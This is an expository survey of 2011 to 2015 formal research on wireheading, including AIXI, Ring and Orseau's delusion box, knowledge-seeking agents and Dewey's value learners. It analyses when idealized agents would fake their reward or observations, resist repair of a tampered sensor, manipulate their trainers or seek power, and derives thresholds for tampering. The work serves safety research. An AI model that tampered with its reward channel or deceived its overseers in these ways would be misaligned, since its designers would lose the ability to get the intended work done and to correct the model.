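# Wireheading and Self-Delusion in Formal Models of Reinforcement-Learning Agents, 2011 to 2015

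## Reward, AIXI and the meaning of wireheading

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a numerical reward that its designer ties to good behaviour. The program tries different actions and comes to favour those that bring more reward. Wireheading is a failure in which the program gains control of the reward signal and gets a high reward without doing the job the designer intended.

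Between 2011 and 2015, a few researchers studied this failure mathematically, asking what an idealized agent, better at learning and planning than any physical machine could be, would do if it could alter its own inputs, reward or program. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, argued that most agents of this kind would feed themselves false observations. Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, proposed replacing reward maximizers with agents that learn what to value. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed scoring outcomes by the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. All of them built on AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfect reward-seeking learner from a 2005 book by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, and their arguments are hard to judge without understanding it.

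### The loop

A robot vacuum cleaner that learns might pick an action several times a second, like driving forward or turning left. After each action, its sensors return an observation, such as a camera image or a bump against a table leg. It also receives a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the amount of dust passing a sensor in the intake. The robot then picks its next action, and this loop repeats for as long as it runs. After some weeks, the robot heads for the hall carpet first because it has received the most reward there so far, although its designer never wrote a rule about the hall.

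Reinforcement learning is attractive because the designer only has to specify what counts as success, and the algorithm learns how to achieve it. The method rests on the reward hypothesis, a working assumption that one can think of every goal or purpose as the maximization of a reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count this hypothesis among their field's dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*.

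*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) divides the use of reinforcement learning into three steps: construct a reward signal that expresses our satisfaction with the agent, design an algorithm that learns to maximize expected reward, and ensure that solving the task brings more reward than the agent could get otherwise. Wireheading is a failure of the last step. A robot vacuum cleaner that can only drive about and suck up dust may well meet that condition, but one that can also write to the memory cell holding its dust count does not, because writing a 1 there brings more reward than any amount of cleaning. The path from the dust sensor to that memory cell is the robot's reward channel. The problem arises because this channel is physical, so a capable enough agent might reach it.

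### The universal agent

Practical reinforcement learning usually reduces a problem to a small one before solving it. Hutter (2011) observed in *Feature Reinforcement Learning* that the field's methods are well developed for small Markov decision processes, in which the present state contains everything that matters for what comes next. A general-purpose agent has to make sense of a long stream of actions, observations and rewards as a whole. The universal agent is a definition of perfect performance at this task.

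In Ring and Orseau's notation, the agent chooses actions *a* from a set *A* and receives observations *o* from a set *O*. The history *h* is the full record so far, (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ), and |*h*| is its length. The environment is a computer program *q* that takes in the agent's actions and outputs observations. The agent does not know which program this is. A program is consistent with *h* if, given the recorded actions, it outputs exactly the recorded observations.

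The agent starts by giving each program *q* a prior weight ρ(*q*) between 0 and 1. The weight of a history *h*, written ρ(*h*), is the sum of the weights of all programs consistent with it. The agent learns by discarding the programs that each new observation contradicts and dividing its belief among the rest in proportion to their weights. The expression ρ(*o* | *ha*) is the share of belief given to programs that output *o* after history *h* and action *a*.

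Two more ingredients describe what the agent is after. The utility function *u*(*h*) gives any history a value between 0 and 1. The horizon function *w*(*t*, *k*) fixes how much an agent deciding at time *t* cares about the utility at step *k*. Two equations combine them:

*v*ₜ(*ha*) = Σₒ ρ(*o* | *ha*) · *v*ₜ(*hao*)

*v*ₜ(*h*) = *w*(*t*, |*h*|) · *u*(*h*) + maxₐ *v*ₜ(*ha*)

The upper equation gives the value of taking action *a* after history *h*, averaged over every observation that might follow and weighted by the agent's beliefs. The lower equation gives the value of a history, which is the utility at this step plus the value of the best next action. Because each equation uses the other, the calculation covers every possible sequence of actions and observations up to the horizon. The agent takes the action with the highest *v*ₜ(*ha*), receives an observation, and repeats the calculation.

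A reinforcement-learning agent is the special case in which each observation splits into a reward *r* and other information, and the utility of a history is its latest reward, *u*(*h*) = *r*₍|ₕ|₎. Its horizon function is 1 up to a fixed number of steps *m* ahead and 0 beyond that. AIXI adds a particular prior, which gives a program of length |*q*| bits the weight 2 to the power −|*q*|, so simpler worlds start with more weight. Ring and Orseau vary the utility and horizon functions to get three other agents, which seek a goal, correct predictions and knowledge respectively.

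AIXI's equations contain no instruction to explore, but the agent explores when the expected gain from the information exceeds the expected loss of reward. It may therefore try even an unlikely route to maximum reward. Suppose that only two programs are still consistent with the history, one of 10 bits and one of 13. AIXI's prior gives the shorter one eight times the weight, so the agent assigns it probability 8/9. Going right yields a reward of 0.5 in both programs. Going left yields 0.2 in the short program and 1 in the long one. With one step remaining, the agent goes right, because the expected reward is 0.5, compared with about 0.29 for going left. With five or more steps remaining, it tries left once. If the long program is the true one, the agent collects 1 at every step from then on, and if not, it has lost 0.3 and goes back to the right.

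Hibbard describes AIXI as "optimal but uncomputable". It is optimal in the sense that it maximizes expected future value under its own prior, which does not guarantee that it will do well in any particular world. The prior depends on program length, which in turn depends on the universal machine, in effect the programming language in which the programs are written. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows how much this choice can matter, using a standard intelligence score that averages an agent's performance over all computable environments and favours simple ones. If the score uses a different universal machine from AIXI's, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. The same paper proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Pareto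 optimality in this class is therefore no reason to prefer AIXI to any other policy.

This weakens the wireheading arguments less than one might think. As Hibbard points out, Ring and Orseau's reasoning works for agents of this form with any prior, and it requires only that the agent take the action it values most. A perverse prior could keep an agent from ever discovering that it can tamper with its reward, but that protection would be accidental, so it hardly counts as a safety feature.

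AIXI is uncomputable, meaning that no computer, however fast, could run it exactly. To sort consistent programs from inconsistent ones, the agent would have to know which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever, and no algorithm can determine that in general. There are bounded versions, such as AIXItl, which a contributor to *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a set of mailing-list comments on Hutter's website, describes as a search through all programs up to a given length for the best one. AIXItl provably matches any program of that length up to constant factors, but these may be so large that the guarantee has little practical use. Ring and Orseau deliberately chose the uncomputable version because, they note, only an incomputable agent can be guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and that guarantee helps in discussing the limits of computable agents. If even an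 optimal agent wireheads, more computing power will not solve the problem.

### An agent outside its world

The equations also assume that AIXI is separate from its environment. AIXI sends out actions and takes in observations, and nothing else passes between it and the world. Its memory of the history is perfect, and its program runs on hardware that is not part of the environment, so no event in the world can damage or rewrite it. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* calls this a "Cartesian barrier", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei, whom AIXI models well, stands outside his environment like someone playing a video game. Emmy, like any robot, lives inside hers and is made of the same stuff as everything around her.

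Ring and Orseau open their delusion paper by calling the outside view "strong" and "unrealistic", and the work of 2011 relaxes it in steps. The companion paper, *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), lets the environment read the agent's code and lets the agent change itself. The delusion paper then gives the agent control over its inputs, through a device that filters what the environment sends, and afterwards lets the environment write the agent's code as well as read it. In 2012, Orseau and Ring examined what follows if the environment can modify the agent's record of its past.

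These steps differ in how far they depart from AIXI. Letting the world rewrite the agent's code requires new equations, because the old ones assume that the same agent will choose all later actions. Letting the agent control its inputs requires no new equations, because AIXI already considers every computable environment, including many in which certain actions change what the agent sees afterwards. The problem with inputs was therefore already present in AIXI. Ring and Orseau similarly describe the environment that contains their device as like any other, with one particular property.

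### Wireheading and its neighbours

The term wireheading goes back to experiments on rats that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. Hibbard (2013) describes the set-up in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. When a rat pushed a bar, current ran through a wire into the reward centre of its brain. The rats neglected eating to keep the current coming. An agent that writes a 1 into its own reward register is doing the same thing. *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning* uses the word in this strict sense, for reinforcement-learning agents that shortcut the reward sensor.

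People often use "reward hacking" to mean wireheading, but the term covers more. Ring and Orseau give the example of a robot whose designers want it to explore, so they reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot soon learns that it can get the maximum reward by turning in circles. Its reward channel is working correctly, because the robot is moving and hitting nothing. The fault is in the designers' rule, and a better rule would fix it. But no rule would help against a robot that overwrites the number the rule produces, which is why the formal papers concentrate on tampering.

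Self-delusion means faking observations, whether or not they include a reward. A vacuum cleaner with no reward signal, which scores its history by how clean the floor looks through its camera, could delude itself by taping a photograph of a spotless floor over the lens. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the reward is part of the observation, so faking it is both wireheading and self-delusion. Hibbard concedes that agents without a reward signal can have no exact counterpart to the wireheaded rat, but he treats Ring and Orseau's input filter as the natural way to extend the idea of wireheading to them.

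In self-modification, the agent changes its own program. The change may be harmless, as when the vacuum cleaner replaces its route planner with a faster one. The agent may also replace its utility function with one that any history satisfies, which leaves the robot no reason to clean. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) treats the two kinds of change separately. Replacing the utility function differs from self-delusion, in which the agent keeps its utility function but feeds it false evidence. Whether a rational agent would ever choose to replace its utility function is a harder question than whether it would tape over a lens.

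### Before 2011

*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) credits Hutter with discussing agents that maximize reward by corrupting its source in the environment. In his 2005 book, Hutter wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might raise their rewards by manipulating or threatening the people who train them, and that AIXI might hack into its reward feedback directly if there were no people to manipulate. He thought AIXI would probably resist because such hacking was unlikely to help its long-term survival, and he compared this to the way most people stay off hard drugs. The comparison is weak because survival matters in AIXI's equations only to the extent that staying in operation brings later reward. The equations therefore give an agent no reason to avoid hacking its reward if it can do so and keep running safely.

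Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, was more pessimistic. An entry on LessWrong (2020), the discussion forum he founded, credits him with arguing that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. It cites a message in the January 2005 archive folder of the SL4 mailing list. In October 2004, another member of the list, Wei Dai, had already written that he did not see how anyone could safely define a utility function for a general AI, and called this a problem "inherited from AIXI". Yudkowsky (2004), in a reply on *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, answered that this was the entire problem of building a friendly AI.

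In *The Basic AI Drives*, presented at the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Steve Omohundro (2008) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their utility functions from modification and their systems for measuring utility from corruption, unless their builders explicitly counteract these tendencies. Whether an agent would corrupt its own measurements depends on what its utility function is about. A vacuum cleaner that values clean floors has every reason to keep its dust sensor accurate, because a false reading would lead it to leave dirt behind. If it values the reading itself, a sensor stuck at 1 is a complete success, and it would defend that sensor against repair. Omohundro's argument had no formal model and left room for both cases, whereas the equations for AIXI define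 utility as the reading itself.

The formal treatment began at AGI-11, the fourth conference in the same series, held in Mountain View, California, from 3 to 6 August 2011. Its proceedings contain 54 long and short papers out of 103 submissions, and three of them concern this subject. Ring and Orseau wrote two together, which open the volume, and Dewey wrote the third, which is six pages long. Ring worked at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano in Switzerland, and Orseau at AgroParisTech and INRA, a university and an agricultural research institute in Paris. Dewey's paper came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the non-profit where Yudkowsky was a research fellow and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Orseau and Ring won the 2011 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize for their two papers. The prize honours Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of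 prediction is the idea behind AIXI's prior.

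## The delusion box

Ring and Orseau asked what a universal agent would do if it could falsify its own inputs. They gave the environment a delusion box, a filter that runs any program the agent sends it and can therefore change what the agent sees. They compared four agents, one each seeking reward, a goal, correct predictions and knowledge, and argued that all but the knowledge-seeking agent would use the box constantly.

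### The construction

The model divides the environment into an inner environment and the delusion box. The inner environment is the world, including the floor, the dust and any people. The box sits between the inner environment and the agent. At step *t*, the inner environment produces an observation *o*ᵉₜ, the box applies a function *d*ₜ to it, and the agent receives the result, *o*ₜ = *d*ₜ(*o*ᵉₜ).

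Each action has two parts, *a*ₜ = ⟨*d*ₜ, *a*ᵉₜ⟩. The program *d*ₜ determines what the box does with the observation, and *a*ᵉₜ is an ordinary action in the inner environment. At the start, the box passes every observation through unchanged.

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner has a small chip between its sensors and its learning program, which it can reprogram. Every action now combines a motor command with a program for the chip. The robot can drive forward while the chip passes on the sensor data unchanged, in which case it works like any other robot vacuum cleaner. It can also drive forward while the chip reports a reward of 1 regardless of the dust, or stand still while the chip replaces the camera image with a picture of a spotless floor.

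For simplicity, Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment has no access to the program in the box, so a person in the room can see that the robot has stopped cleaning but cannot read the chip. The agent does not know at first that its actions have two parts. It has a long list of possible actions and must learn that some of them change what it observes without changing anything in the room.

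The box represents any way an agent might alter its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning* later used a narrower version, a function that alters only the reward and depends on the state of the world. In that version, an agent deludes itself by bringing about a state in which its reward sensor gives a false reading.

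### Four agents

All four agents use the value equations of the universal agent and differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

| Agent | Utility *u*(*h*) | Horizon *w*(*t*, *k*) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward | 1 up to *m* steps ahead, then 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | 2ᵗ⁻ᵏ, which halves with each step of delay |
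| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent correctly predicts its next observation, otherwise 0 | 1 up to *m* steps ahead, then 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(*h*) | 1 at exactly *m* steps ahead, otherwise 0 |

The reward-seeking agent is an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, such as AIXI. The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once and judges success by its observations alone. The prediction-seeking agent always guesses the observation it believes is most probable.

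The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is less obvious. The quantity ρ(*h*) is the total weight of all the programs that still fit the history, so it falls whenever an observation rules some of them out. Suppose that the agent can open a door or stare at a wall, and that half of the remaining weight lies on programs with a cat behind the door. Opening the door halves ρ(*h*) whether or not the cat is there. Every program agrees on what the wall looks like, so staring at it leaves ρ(*h*) unchanged, and the agent opens the door. (A utility of −ρ(*h*) is negative, although the paper defines utilities as lying between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to it fixes this without affecting any choice.)

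### When faking the input pays

Statement 1 is that the reward-seeking agent will use the box. Its reward is part of its observation, so it can program the box to output a reward of 1 at every step. How soon it does so depends on how strongly it believes the box exists.

Let *P* be the probability that the agent gives to the box's existence, and let *r* be the average reward per step that it expects without using the box. If the agent sends the faking program and the box exists, it gets 1 at each step. If the box does not exist, it still gets something, or at worst nothing. The value per step of using the box is therefore at least

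*P* · 1 = *P*

If the agent does not use the box, it gets *r* on average in the case where the box exists. In the case where there is no box, it cannot get more than 1. The value per step of honest work is therefore at most

*P* · *r* + (1 − *P*) · 1 = 1 − *P*(1 − *r*)

Using the box is certain to be better once the lower bound on faking exceeds the upper bound on honesty:

*P* > 1 − *P*(1 − *r*)

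*P*(2 − *r*) > 1

*P* > 1/(2 − *r*)

A vacuum cleaner that earns a reward of 0.5 per step from cleaning will use the box once *P* exceeds 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If it earns 0.9 per step, the threshold rises to 1/1.1, or about 0.91, because it has less to gain from the box. If cleaning always earned the full reward of 1, the agent would have no reason to use the box.

These thresholds are upper limits, because two assumptions in the derivation raise them: that an agent earns nothing for ever after a failed attempt at faking, and that honest work in a world without a box earns the maximum. An agent that can try the box once and go back to work will act on much weaker evidence. Suppose the robot earning 0.9 per step has 1,000 steps left, and one attempt will show it whether the box works. Success would gain it 100 units of reward over the remaining steps and failure would lose it 0.9, so it should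 try if it believes the chance of success is more than about 0.009. With only ten steps left, success would gain it 1 unit, and the required chance rises to about 0.47.

Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine would use the box too. A Gödel machine, designed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. The proof requirement guards against mistaken changes, but it would not keep the agent from using the box, because doing so increases its expected utility.

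Statement 2 is that the goal-seeking agent will also use the box. Suppose that the robot's goal is to see a clean image of each of three rooms. Let *f* be the length of the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal, here 3, and let *n* be the number of steps that the honest plan takes, say 10. The agent's horizon function halves the value of the goal with each step of delay. If the box exists, faking the images reaches the goal in *f* steps, so the value of using the box is at least *P* · 2⁻ᶠ. Honest work takes *n* steps whether or not the box exists, so its value is at most 2⁻ⁿ. The agent uses the box no later than when

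*P* · 2⁻ᶠ > 2⁻ⁿ, that is, *P* > 2ᶠ⁻ⁿ

With lengths of 3 and 10, the threshold is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.008. The robot will try to fake the three images even if it thinks it has less than a 1% chance of succeeding. If the honest plan took only four steps, the threshold would be 0.5. If it took three, the robot would gain nothing by faking the images, because that would take just as long.

The very low threshold comes from the steep horizon function. If the value of the goal fell by only 1% per step, a seven-step delay would matter little, and the threshold would be about 0.93. Ring and Orseau call their condition easy to satisfy whenever faking the goal is quicker than achieving it. This is true of an agent that halves the value of its goal at every step, but a patient goal-seeker needs nearly as much certainty as a reward-seeker that receives high rewards.

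### Prediction and knowledge

The prediction-seeking agent benefits from a predictable world, and the box can provide one. The argument for Statement 3 starts from Hutter's result on how many mistakes a predictor makes while learning. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so the predictor makes roughly −log₂ ρ(*q*) mistakes before it learns an environment with initial weight ρ(*q*).

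Suppose that the programs containing a delusion box have a combined weight of 2⁻²⁰ and that the true environment, which is one of them, has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The agent needs about 20 mistakes to learn that its world contains a box, but about 1,000 to learn which world it is in. Once programs with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent sets the box to output something trivial, such as an endless string of zeros. It then makes no more mistakes, so it never learns which of these worlds it is in.

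Statement 4 reverses this reasoning for the knowledge-seeking agent. The agent learns nothing from an endless row of zeros from the box, because every program that contains a box predicts the same zeros. If it always uses the box, ρ(*h*) can never fall below the combined weight of those programs, which is 2⁻²⁰ in the example. By observing the inner environment instead, it can rule out one program after another and bring ρ(*h*) down towards 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. This serves the agent better, so it will not consistently use the box.

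A knowledge-seeking robot might still use the chip sometimes, even if not consistently. For example, it could send the chip various programs to find out how it responds, since the chip is also something to learn about. It would stop once it had nothing more to learn from the chip.

### Which agents go blind

The box affects the three self-deluding agents differently. The reward-seeking agent gets utility only from the reward, so it can have the box set the reward to 1 and pass on all other information. The vacuum cleaner would then receive full reward while its camera still showed the room as it was, including anyone coming to repair the chip. Ring and Orseau compare this agent to a human drug user but note that, unlike the human, it keeps its ability to reason and its information about the world.

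The goal-seeking agent cannot separate the two in this way, because its utility depends on the observations themselves. It must replace the camera images to satisfy a goal about them. The prediction-seeking agent has an even stronger reason to block out the world, since any real observation might surprise it. Ring and Orseau consider the way both agents blind themselves closer to the human case.

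The goal-seeking agent has to fake its observations only until it reaches its goal, whereas the prediction-seeking agent has to keep faking them to keep scoring. Once the goal-seeking agent has reached its goal, every action has a value of zero, and under the paper's rule for ties it takes the first action in its list. Whether an agent is blind to the world matters more when something in the world can destroy its program, a possibility that Statements 5 to 7 address.

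### How much the arguments prove

Ring and Orseau present their results as statements with supporting arguments, which they describe as less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Hibbard likewise observes that the arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". But he adds that they still apply if the agent plans with the single most probable model of its environment instead of a weighted mixture of models, because the value equations stay the same.

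*P* is the combined probability of all programs in which some box exists, but the boxes in different programs may need different instructions. A robot could be certain that some sequence of signals would reprogram its chip and still have no idea which sequence. The threshold for the reward-seeking agent should therefore use the probability that particular instructions will work, which may be much lower than the probability that a box exists.

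The arguments avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent has already explored its environment and that its belief in the box is high enough for the argument to hold. The assumption appears in a footnote, which cites Orseau (2010), *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, for the proof technique. That paper shows why one cannot take such exploration for granted. It proves that AIXI can behave suboptimally in a certain sense, and it extends the result to agents with infinite horizons and with any fixed prior.

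The proof considers an agent that stops exploring. Suppose the vacuum cleaner gets a steady reward from cleaning and loses some reward in each of a few early experiments with its chip. It eventually concludes that another experiment is not worth the risk and never touches the chip again. Suppose a second environment is identical up to the last experiment, but touching the chip after that would give full reward for ever. Both environments produce the same history, so the agent behaves the same way in both and never gets the higher reward available in the second.

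This fits poorly with the 2011 paper, in which Ring and Orseau expect each learning agent eventually to behave like a counterpart that knows the true environment. For the reward-seeking agent, Statement 1 establishes only that it will use the box if it comes to believe strongly enough that it can. An agent that settles early into earning reward without the box may never come to believe this strongly enough.

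This is not very reassuring, for two reasons. A universal agent learns from everything it observes, so it could find out about the chip from a wiring diagram or from watching a repair, without experimenting. And people who want a capable agent will try to overcome its reluctance to explore, for example by making it act at random now and then. Those random actions would also make the agent more likely to find a way to control its reward.

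Statement 4 has a different weakness. Its argument is about a version of the knowledge-seeking agent that already knows the true environment, whereas the arguments for the other three agents are about agents that learn. This version chooses actions with full knowledge of the environment, but it still scores a history by how many programs a learner would have eliminated. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to choose in much the same way, and in their discussion they state without further argument that it will avoid constant use of the box.

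Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proved the same year that for a class of horizon functions the knowledge-seeking learning agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that the value of its behaviour approaches the best possible value over time. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) attributes this advantage to the agent's focus on exploration. A reward-seeking agent must weigh what it might learn against the reward it gives up, and may stop exploring too soon. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a knowledge-seeking agent does not face this trade-off. The problem that weakens Statements 1 to 3 therefore does not affect Statement 4 in the same way, but Orseau's proof covers only deterministic environments.

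### Noise as a delusion

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent "may be best suited to implement an Artificial General Intelligence". Orseau explained why in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. He said an agent can fake a reward but not knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into the environment. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

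In the same interview, Orseau described a serious defect in the 2011 agent. It works only in deterministic environments and may treat noise as information, so it could stare at a detuned television for ever. He accepted that one might well call this self-delusion.

The agent's hypotheses are all deterministic programs, so none of them can describe the television as random. Each program predicts a particular sequence of flickering dots, and every new dot eliminates the programs that predicted something else. The agent's utility therefore keeps rising, although the agent learns nothing that helps it understand the rest of the world.

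Statement 4 also relies on the unstated assumption that the code in the delusion box cannot generate random observations. If the vacuum cleaner's chip has a random-number generator, the robot can give itself an unlimited supply of observations that it cannot predict, and it has no need to look at the room.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, repaired the agent in two steps. They allowed hypotheses that assign probabilities to observations, so that "this screen shows random dots" became something the agent could believe. They also changed what the agent maximizes. Their agent, KL-KSA, values an observation by how much it changes the agent's beliefs. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the agent its name. If *w*(ν) is the agent's belief in hypothesis ν before an observation and *w*′(ν) its belief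 afterwards, the information gained is

Σ *w*′(ν) · log₂(*w*′(ν)/*w*(ν)), summed over all hypotheses ν

Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.5 to there being a cat behind a door and 0.5 to there not being one. Opening the door moves one of these probabilities to 1 and the other to 0, a gain of 1 bit of information. Watching a television that shows one of 256 equally likely patterns gives the agent no information about the cat, because each pattern has probability 1/256 under either hypothesis, so its beliefs don't change. An agent that values observations only for being improbable would score the pattern at 8 bits and the door at 1, so it would choose the television.

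Both changes are necessary. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that the two measures coincide when every hypothesis is deterministic, so an agent with only such hypotheses would stay in front of the television under either measure.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of universal agents, shows the difference in a small grid world. A tile next to the agent's starting position emits random observations from a very large set. Two agents that value improbable observations stop exploring and keep watching the tile, while KL-KSA ignores it. The designers built this world to trap those two agents, so it shows that the defect can occur but not how often it would occur elsewhere.

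The change in what the agent values also removes the motive to build a television inside the delusion box, since noise the agent made itself would not change its beliefs. Orseau and colleagues also show that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids traps it could not escape, because they offer nothing more to learn. An agent designed only to predict well might jump into a trap because everything there is predictable. Sarkar, Al-Ars and Bertels later extended KL-KSA to quantum environments in *QKSA*.

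The older measure also has a problem in deterministic worlds. Some programs in a universal prior eventually stop producing observations, so their weight disappears from ρ(*h*) even though the agent has learned nothing. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* gives an example in which an agent can distinguish two environments only by taking one particular action, and may fail to seek knowledge if it does not correct for the missing weight.

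### What a knowledge-seeker is good for

Hibbard's more basic objection was that knowledge-seeking agents have very specialized utility and horizon functions, whereas he wanted a way to avoid self-delusion in the many kinds of agent that people might design. His own remedy was to compute utility from the agent's learned model of the world.

The objection is strong because a knowledge-seeking vacuum cleaner has no reason to clean for its own sake. It would clean a carpet to find out what lay under the dust, and it would tip the dust back out if it expected to learn more that way. Ring and Orseau say that this agent behaves as designed, meaning that it does what its utility function describes. Their reward-seeking agent fails because its designers wanted something else from it, and a knowledge-seeking agent would fail in the same way for anyone who wanted more than knowledge. Orseau presents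 the agent as completely autonomous because it needs no teacher, but that independence is a drawback for an owner who wants the carpet cleaned.

Curiosity can also be dangerous. KL-KSA avoids traps that would end its own learning, but its utility function gives no weight to harm that leaves its learning intact. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, address the wider problem that an agent that explores everything may do something irreversible. They propose an agent that is guaranteed only to approach a mentor's performance, and they describe its exploration as safe.

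Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, go further and argue that a curious universal agent will seek power even when power brings no immediate reward. They start from Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that learns by predicting its own behaviour. They reinterpret a term that pulls those predictions towards the optimal policy as a drive towards empowerment, which measures how many distinguishable futures an agent can bring about. An agent with this drive would prefer a situation with many options to one with few, even if both gave the same reward.

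The paper is entirely theoretical, and its key step is loose because it depends on rearranging the term and reversing its sign. Empowerment also differs from what KL-KSA maximizes, since controlling many futures is not the same as learning which hypothesis is true. A simpler argument leads to a similar conclusion. Telescopes, laboratories and computers help an agent learn, so an agent that values only knowledge has a reason to acquire them, including from people who are using them for something else.

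### Universal agents with other utilities

The 2011 paper uses several utility functions but does not address when an optimal policy exists for a given one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) address this question in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They remark that Orseau's general setting suggests a wide class of utility functions but does not develop it rigorously, and they prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility.

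They give an example of what goes wrong otherwise. An agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* gives a reward of 1 − 1/*t*. Waiting one more step always increases the reward slightly, but never pressing gives no reward, so no policy is best. The four agents of 2011 avoid this problem at any single decision, because their horizon functions either stop at a fixed distance or shrink quickly. The reward-seeking agent would still never press the button. Its horizon moves forward with each step, so its best plan is always to press the button *m* steps later.

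A continuous utility function does not stop an agent from using the delusion box. A function that counts the clean camera images in the next thousand steps is continuous, but an agent that maximizes it has an incentive to fake the images. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, instead examine the assumption that the agent is separate from its environment. They prove that failures people commonly attribute to AIXI as a model of an embedded agent do occur within the theory, focusing on a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

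## Dewey's case for replacing reward with learned values

Dewey asked what to build in place of reward maximizers, whose use of a delusion box Ring and Orseau studied. He started from I. J. Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion, in which very intelligent machines repeatedly improve themselves. Whether human values are fulfilled would then depend on the machines' goals. He argued that reward cannot give such a machine human goals. His alternative was the value learner, an agent that must learn from evidence what to value.

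### Why reward falls short

A reward maximizer's only final goal, or thing it pursues for its own sake, is observed reward. The owner of the robot vacuum cleaner wants a clean floor, but the robot cleans only because, in this house, moving dust past a sensor brings reward. The owner's goal is at best a means to the robot's goal, and the robot will abandon it if it finds a better way to get reward.

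Designers who want clean floors therefore cannot give the agent that goal. They can only arrange its environment so that reward follows cleaning, for example by sealing the dust sensor, locking the memory cell that holds the reward, or having a person inspect the floor before releasing any reward. These measures work as long as cleaning is easier than getting around them. A more intelligent robot is better at cleaning, but also at picking the lock or persuading the inspector. Dewey concludes that reward maximization is unfit for very capable agents, which would often pursue goals that conflict with people's.

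The premise about final goals is true by definition of any agent that maximizes expected reward, though a program trained with rewards may not become such an agent. The premise about intelligence is more open to doubt, because designers can improve their defences too. In a Usenet thread on Dewey's draft from April 2011, Curt Welch described an arms race between growing intelligence and the safeguards against wireheading. He thought that if safeguards can only get so good, agents can only get so intelligent, because any agent that outgrew its safeguards would wirehead. But the agent has the advantage, because it needs only one route to the reward, while the designers have to block every route before they know what the agent will be capable of.

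### An agent made of hardware

In the abstract, an agent is a function that takes a history and returns an action. Dewey's argument concerns machines in the real world, so he introduced the term "agent implementation" for a physical structure that computes this function as long as nothing in its surroundings interferes. If a robot vacuum cleaner ruins its circuits by driving into a puddle, for example, its behaviour may no longer match the function.

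AIXI's equations take the agent's later choices as given, but Dewey's agents predict their own later actions as well as their observations, so they can take the puddle into account. Dewey does not specify the probability function needed for these predictions, and most of the difficulty lies in specifying it.

### Three ways to choose an action

Let *h*′ be a complete history that begins with the history so far, *h*, and an action *a*, and runs to the agent's last step, *m*. The agent gives each such history a probability P(*h*′ | *ha*). A reward maximizer values the action at

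Σ P(*h*′ | *ha*) · (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₘ), summed over all complete histories *h*′

and takes the action with the highest value. This is a simplified form of AIXI's rule.

The observation-utility maximizer replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function of the whole history:

Σ P(*h*′ | *ha*) · *U*(*h*′)

The designer writes *U* into the agent's program, so the agent needs no reward from outside and has no reward channel to seize. For the vacuum cleaner, *U* could add a point for every room cleaned and deduct ten for every sound of breaking china. The rule doesn't guarantee better goals, though, because *U* could also add up the rewards in the history, which would make the agent a reward maximizer again. The designer also has the difficult task of writing down everything that matters before switching the agent on.

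The value learner lightens that burden. It has a pool of possible utility functions and weighs each by the probability that it is the right one:

Σ P(*h*′ | *ha*) · Σ P(*U* | *h*′) · *U*(*h*′), where the inner sum runs over the pool

The designer now only has to know what counts as evidence about the right utility function, not the function itself. The owner might want the carpets as clean as possible, or she might care more about quiet evenings. If she shouts at the robot to stop at nine o'clock, that is evidence that she cares more about quiet.

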